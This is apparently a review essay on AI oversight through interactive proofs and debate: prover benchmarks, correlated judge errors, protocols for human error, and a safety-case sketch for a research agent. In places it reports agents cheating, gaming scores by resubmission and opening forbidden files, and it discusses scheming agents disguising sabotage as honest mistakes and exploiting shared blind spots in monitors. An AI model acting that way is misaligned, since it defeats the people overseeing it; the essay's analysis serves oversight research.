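Many of the problems would be too hard to solve in general, but each case has a hidden structure that makes it manageable. In the simplest graph case, both graphs have the same number of points, and every point has three neighbours. Two colours are enough to colour one graph so that no neighbours match, but the other graph contains a loop of odd length, which makes this impossible. A prover that notices this difference can identify all 24 shuffled copies with a short program.

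Each model worked as an agent that could write and run code. It had 600 seconds and one attempt. The software that connects the model to its tools is called a harness, and Shu and colleagues tested ten models in eleven combinations:

| Model | Harness | Certificates (36) | Interactive (40) | Tools (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | Claude Code | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
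| Claude 5 Sonnet | Claude Code | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Codex | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Codex | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Codex | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

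The best agent convinced the interactive verifiers of 60% of true claims, and the weakest convinced them of 7.5%. In three repeat runs, Sol succeeded in an average of 21 of the 40 interactive cases and Terra in 9.3.

These rates are a poor guide to rates in ordinary use, because Shu and colleagues chose difficult cases. They kept a case only if Sol could complete it when given the hidden structure and a reference solution, and if at least one weaker model failed without that help. This filter may also favour Sol slightly, since it removes cases that Sol can't complete even with the solution.

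The scores also depend on whether the models have tools. On 18 of the certificate cases, Sol passed 12 with tools and Terra passed 10, while each passed 2 without them.

### Slips, missing methods and false claims

Shu and colleagues examined why Sol and Terra failed interactive cases. Sol, the stronger model, failed 16. In eight of them it never found an adequate method, and in the other eight it had a sound approach but made a mistake in calculation, programming or bookkeeping, or didn't finish. Terra failed 31, and in 24 of those it had no adequate method.

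A separate label covers faults in carrying out the protocol, such as formatting a message badly or losing track of the verifier's challenges. Seven of Sol's 16 failed runs received this label, as did 18 of Terra's 31. It also covers opening forbidden files, so it doesn't cleanly separate honest mistakes from rule-breaking.

Every claim in the benchmark is true, so these results could not include attempts to prove false ones. Shu and colleagues propose a version in which the agent faces one verifier for a claim and another for its opposite, and earns credit only if exactly one accepts. They haven't published any scores from it. Until someone does, protection against a model that argues for a false claim depends on the proved soundness bounds.

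Several changes on the prover's side reduced the failures. With ordinary instructions, Terra passed nine interactive cases. Practical advice, such as to record the verifier's messages and leave time to submit, raised this to 14. General hints about the mathematics reduced the cases without an adequate method from 24 to 18, but near misses rose from seven to 13 and the score stayed at nine. When Shu and colleagues explained how they had built each instance and outlined a strategy, Terra passed 22.

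More time might also help, because Sol's failed runs averaged 532 seconds, close to the limit, compared with 269 seconds for its successful ones.

Extra attempts would probably help Sol more than Terra. Terra's score on the interactive cases had a standard deviation of 0.6 over three runs, whereas an independent 23% chance of passing each case would give about 2.7. Terra therefore seems to pass and fail mostly the same cases each time, though three runs are too few to be sure. Sol's standard deviation was 2.6, close to the 3.2 that independent chances would give. Ten attempts would raise a liar's chance of success in the graph protocol from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to at most 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is still negligible.

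### Where a more forgiving verifier would help

The six families differ in how well they could tolerate a prover's mistakes. The protocol for circuit image size already tolerates them. When the claim is true, a perfect prover can answer each of the 128 trials with probability at least 80%, but it needs to answer only 64 to pass. A prover that got wrong a fifth of the trials it could have answered would still pass more than 99% of the time. When the claim is false, each trial has a solution with probability at most 25%, so a dishonest prover has almost no chance of reaching 64.

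The graph protocol requires all 24 answers to be right. A prover that identifies each graph correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, passes only 79% of the time. If the verifier allowed one wrong answer, that prover would pass 98% of the time, and the chance of passing by guessing would rise from one in 17 million to one in 670,000. This calculation is not in the paper. The change would probably help few of the agents that failed, because an agent with a working program usually gets every graph right and one without a method can only guess.

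The sum-check, circuit and formula protocols leave no such room for error, because they use exact arithmetic modulo a prime. An agent with the right method but a bug in its program would do better to test its messages before sending them.

### Verifiers that learn

Nobody can write an exact verifier for some tasks, such as deciding whether a program does what a customer described in ordinary language. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies systems in which the verifier is also a neural network, which learns from labelled examples how to question the prover and when to accept its answers.

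A verifier can be trained to minimise either its average error or its worst-case error. Minimising the average error produces a verifier that is usually right, although a prover might still fool it with certain faulty programs. Minimising the worst-case error aims to keep the chance of being fooled low for every program, which is closer to soundness. But researchers can measure the worst case only on the examples they have and against the provers they have tried.

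A well-chosen game doesn't close this gap by itself, as an earlier design by Anil and colleagues shows. In that design, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for some problems, the verifier's best strategy in this game may not give a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be a best strategy, so successful training wouldn't establish soundness.

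Testing can't easily replace the missing proof. If a dishonest prover fails in all of 1,000 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. Matching the bound for the graph protocol would take about 50 million failures in a row, and another prover might still succeed more often.

A learned verifier might also come to tolerate the mistakes that honest provers often make. That would improve completeness, but nobody would have chosen the tolerance or calculated how much a dishonest prover could exploit it.

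Hammond and Adam-Day describe an experiment in which Kirchner and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models in such a game. The helpful prover became more accurate, meaning it made fewer honest errors. The verifier became harder to fool, though this result covers only the attacks that the experiment included.

### People and models as checkers

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a provable bound that holds even when a person does the checking, provided there are known upper limits on how often each check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. A claim is rejected as soon as one check fails, so the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

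Suppose a false claim passes each correctly performed check at most half the time. If the person makes a mistake on 1% of checks, seven checks keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 1%. If the model also answers inadequately 1% of the time, a true claim passes all seven about 87% of the time. Reducing the risk to one in a million takes 21 checks, and a true claim passes all of those only about 66% of the time.

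The paper also reports simulations in which one language model, the verifier, questioned another, the prover, about difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The prover was trying to answer correctly, so its errors were honest. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. In two further tests, the prover was instructed to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. Those tests measure resistance to persuasion by one kind of prover. No person took part, so the simulations don't estimate the errors people make when checking answers.

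### What debate experiments measure

Experiments with debate usually report how often the judge chooses the right answer. In 2023 and 2024, several groups compared debate with consultancy, in which one person or model argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises their results as showing that judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, so these results are mainly about persuasion.

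Later experiments gave mixed support for debate. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate outperformed consultancy but added relatively little to what the judge could do alone. Their debaters had not been trained to debate. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training debaters improved the judge's accuracy, but training the consultants did not.

None of these accuracy figures measures an honest debater's error rate. A debater defending the true answer can lose by making a false step, by overlooking its opponent's false step, or because the judge misunderstands a sound argument. Suppose the judge picks the true answer in 80% of debates. The debaters might be perfect and the judge wrong a fifth of the time, or the judge might be perfect and the honest debater might make a mistake that loses the debate a fifth of the time. Better judges would raise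 accuracy only in the first case.

The theoretical guarantees depend on each of these rates separately. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, a judge that is right about every step it checks can still reach the wrong verdict if Bob overlooks a decisive lie by Alice. An experiment could estimate how often Bob does this by planting known errors in Alice's arguments and counting how many he fails to challenge. It could also plant errors in an honest debater's argument and measure how much the judge's accuracy falls.

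Kenton and colleagues studied gaps in ability between the debaters and the judge to test whether a weak judge can supervise strong models. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate depends on the gap between the two debaters, and can fail if Alice is much more capable than Bob. Testing this would require having a weaker model defend the truth against a stronger one, with the same judge throughout.

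## When the errors are systematic or shared

The easiest way to match two debaters in ability is to build both from the same model. They are then likely to make the same mistakes, and neither will challenge a mistake that both have made. Panels of judges and repeated runs have a similar weakness, because they work only if some judges or runs avoid the mistakes that others make.

Suppose five judges each give the wrong verdict in 10% of cases, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If they always err together, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and four of the five judges add nothing. Real panels fall in between. If the five share one verdict in a fifth of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is wrong in about 2.7% of cases. Adding judges then helps little, since even a panel of a thousand would still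 be wrong in 2% of cases because of the shared verdicts.

A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In the last example r is 0.2, so the five judges count as 2.8 independent judges. No panel of this kind, however large, can count as more than 1/r, or five.

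Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the 94% expected of nine independent judges. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and that 94%. People disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the nine models were also equivalent to only two independent judges when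 they compared pairs of replies.

More accurate judges can be even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. The models picked the better of two replies 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Adding a second copy of a smaller judge, trained from a different random seed, raised its panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models alone reached 93.3%, so independence helps less when it comes from less accurate judges.

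### Steps that nobody challenges

Spot checks work well when the prover's errors are correlated, because the verifier chooses where to look, but they work badly when the judge's own errors are systematic. If 1% of a list is false, 459 random checks find a false entry 99% of the time. A judge who overlooks half the false entries at random needs 919 checks to do the same. But if the judge always overlooks certain kinds of false entry, a dishonest prover can use only those kinds, and the judge won't find them with any number of checks.

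In most forms of debate, the judge sees only what Bob challenges. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and each debater misjudges 1% of them. If their errors are independent, about 1% of arguments contain a false step that neither debater notices. If they misjudge the same steps, about 63% of arguments contain one. Bob accepts the false step for the same reason that Alice wrote it, so the judge never examines it. Repeating the debate with the same two models gives the same result.

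Shared errors do more harm when the judge trusts agreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes a judge who almost always adopts an answer on which two AI advisers agree. Such trust is reasonable if the advisers know more than the judge, but it also leads the judge to accept nearly every mistake they share.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for a similar system, in which an auditor flags suspicious answers for a judge. The remedy is for the judge to also review a random share of the unflagged answers. In a debate, a judge who reviewed 5% of the unchallenged steps would find a given false step in 1 debate out of 20 on average, and would have a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 90 debates. Repetition works again because the judge makes a new random selection each time, even though the debaters repeat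 the same errors. The protocol of Li and colleagues has the same advantage, since Bob picks subclaims at random instead of following his own doubts. Both methods still need a judge who recognises the error when they see it.

### Steering around human error

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving start with a computation that consults people and would be safe if their answers were right, or wrong only at random. They then assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. They measure this fraction over a broad distribution of questions, μ, whereas in the robust computations of Chen, Kalai and Xi it is a fraction of the questions that one computation asks.

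The protocol lets Bob simulate the human errors. He chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer. The real errors also affect at most a fraction ε of the questions, so a conclusion that holds under Bob's most damaging choice also holds under the real errors, and nobody has to locate them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to such errors. For example, if Bob marks every question about statistical methods, she has to support her claim in some other way.

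Bob cannot write his rule out, because it covers every possible question. Hilton and Irving replace the rule with a saved copy of Bob called Cliff. Cliff decides whether to reject a question, and the protocol then restores him to his saved state, so his answers follow one fixed rule. The protocol also tests him on random questions from μ to make sure he does not reject too many. Alice and Bob then debate, and both can predict what Cliff will do.

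Hilton and Irving point out several weaknesses. Cliff must think through a great deal in advance. Building him up gradually might help, but different branches of an argument can ask overlapping questions, and it is unclear how to divide his allowance between them. Debaters with limited computing power can also consider only sets of errors that have an efficient description.

The choice of μ is a deeper difficulty. A low error rate on the questions people normally receive gives little protection if trained debaters concentrate on the ones people get wrong. Developers can observe the questions that trained debaters ask, and could measure ε on those instead. But they would still have to assume that people rarely err on those questions, and the questions may change as training continues.

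A reader of the post raised the opposite worry, that Bob may be too powerful. Usually only a tiny share of all questions is relevant to any one claim. If μ covers a thousand equally common topics and ε is 1%, Bob can reject ten whole topics. Alice then cannot defend a true claim whose evidence comes from ten topics or fewer, however good that evidence is. Protecting against human error in this way therefore greatly weakens completeness.

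Nobody knows how to set ε, because the most important questions often have no known right answer. One suggestion in the discussion of the post is to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another is to raise ε until the debates stop making progress, then lower it a little. The second method would measure how much error the arguments can tolerate, which may be less than the error people actually make.

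### Honest researchers and misleading evidence

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving apply similar concerns to AI agents that do safety research. They describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. They assume the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

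Many research tasks have no clear test of success, and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are those that reviewers tend to miss. Some may be mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested.

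The assessment could be wrong even if every paper is right within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial chance of scheming is 10%, and that each paper would certainly be reassuring if the agent were safe and would be reassuring half the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring ones reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 9,200. If there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes all the papers reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming, the chance of scheming falls only to about one in 90, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

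In other fields, later experiments often expose such mistakes, but here the experiment that exposes them may be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate does not yet solve the problem, because existing protocols combine subclaims by simple rules, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain findings that are correlated in complicated ways.

The strongest reply, posted in the discussion of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, is that people already discount work they don't trust. They will know that AI-generated research contains mistakes, even if they can't say where, so a million such papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones. If so, weak evidence would be a bigger problem than overconfidence, which in proof-system terms means a loss of completeness more than of soundness.

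This is plausible, but it works only if people discount by roughly the right amount. A reader who allows for a 10% chance of a shared flaw arrives at one in 90, but if the real chance is 50%, the answer should be about one in 19. The papers look equally reassuring either way, so readers can't tell from them how likely a shared flaw is.

Others think enough of the research is easy to check. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that researchers can measure progress in many areas and will still be able to read the work of agents at roughly human level. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that much empirical safety research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Leike also suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would remove random errors, but models with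 the same training could all repeat the same error.

One experiment supports the optimists where success is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, much as a lying prover benefits from unlimited attempts at a proof. The monitor that approved the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% may leave out tricks that this model fails to recognise. The held-out benchmark is better evidence because it does not depend on the monitor's judgment, but many tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues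 have no such benchmark.

### A safety case with an error rate

A safety case gives evidence and reasoning that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketch one for an AI agent trained through debate to do research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The agent can make some mistakes, but the argument requires its error rate to be at most ε. The sketch does not give a value for ε.

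To establish the error bound ε, developers first have to show that training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play. Training falls short of this if a model deliberately avoids some successful strategies, because they are then never reinforced. UK AISI says nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. Developers then have to show that debaters who play this well are wrong on at most a fraction ε′ of questions. That requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, conclusions that survive small errors in the subclaims, and judges whose systematic errors are limited. Finally, continued training during use has to keep the error rate from drifting above ε, which is slightly larger than ε′.

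The judges in this plan are models that simulate people, so developers need to limit systematic errors in both the people's judgments and the simulation. Random errors should average out during training. Developers could test people on questions with known answers, but the results might not carry over to other questions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that human biases are a serious problem for debate. The simulation may also respond to debate differently from the people it replaces. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference between human and AI judges.

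An average error rate is enough only if no single error is catastrophic. Let R be the most that one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. UK AISI gives a bound on the total loss of order

Rk√T + Rε′T.

The first term is the loss incurred during learning, and it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second comes from the errors that remain after training. With ε′ = 0.1% and a million decisions, it allows for about 1,000 errors of the worst kind. That may be acceptable if each one wastes an afternoon's work, but not if a single error could cause a disaster, because retraining would come too late to prevent it.

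The sketch therefore treats every remaining error as if a hostile system had chosen it, and argues that effective sabotage would take some number Z of bad actions, more than the agent could manage in one run. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1%, and Z is 30. The agent makes ten errors on average. If they are independent, it reaches 30 about once in four million runs. But the average would be the same if the agent made no errors in 99% of runs and got a tenth of its actions wrong in the rest, and it would exceed 30 in one run out of 100. Developers who know only the average can guarantee only that the chance of reaching 30 is at most one in three. UK AISI suggests using a probability distribution for ε, which would have to include this kind of clustering. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to carry a plan into the next run, but the agent keeps its blind spots.

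The final paper also goes through several debates, and the company uses it only if it wins them all. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of missing a serious flaw, five debates all miss it once in 100,000 times. If the debates share the same blind spot, they still all miss it 10% of the time.

The sketch has no separate rate for honest errors, so it doesn't show how many sound papers this check rejects. If an honest agent has an independent 5% chance of losing each debate about a sound paper, it wins five out of five 77% of the time but 20 out of 20 only 36% of the time. Requiring only 17 wins out of 20 would raise that 36% to 98%, and a flawed paper with an independent 10% chance of surviving each debate would still almost never pass. But to relax the check safely, the company would also need to know how often the same error recurs across debates.

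Honest errors also use up the allowance for bad actions, because the sketch counts every error as possible sabotage. Even if ordinary mistakes account for eight of the ten expected errors, developers can't safely count only the other two against Z, because a scheming agent could make its sabotage look like ordinary mistakes. Developers could use a measured rate of honest error to estimate how many errors a well-meaning agent would make, but not to show that the errors they see are honest.
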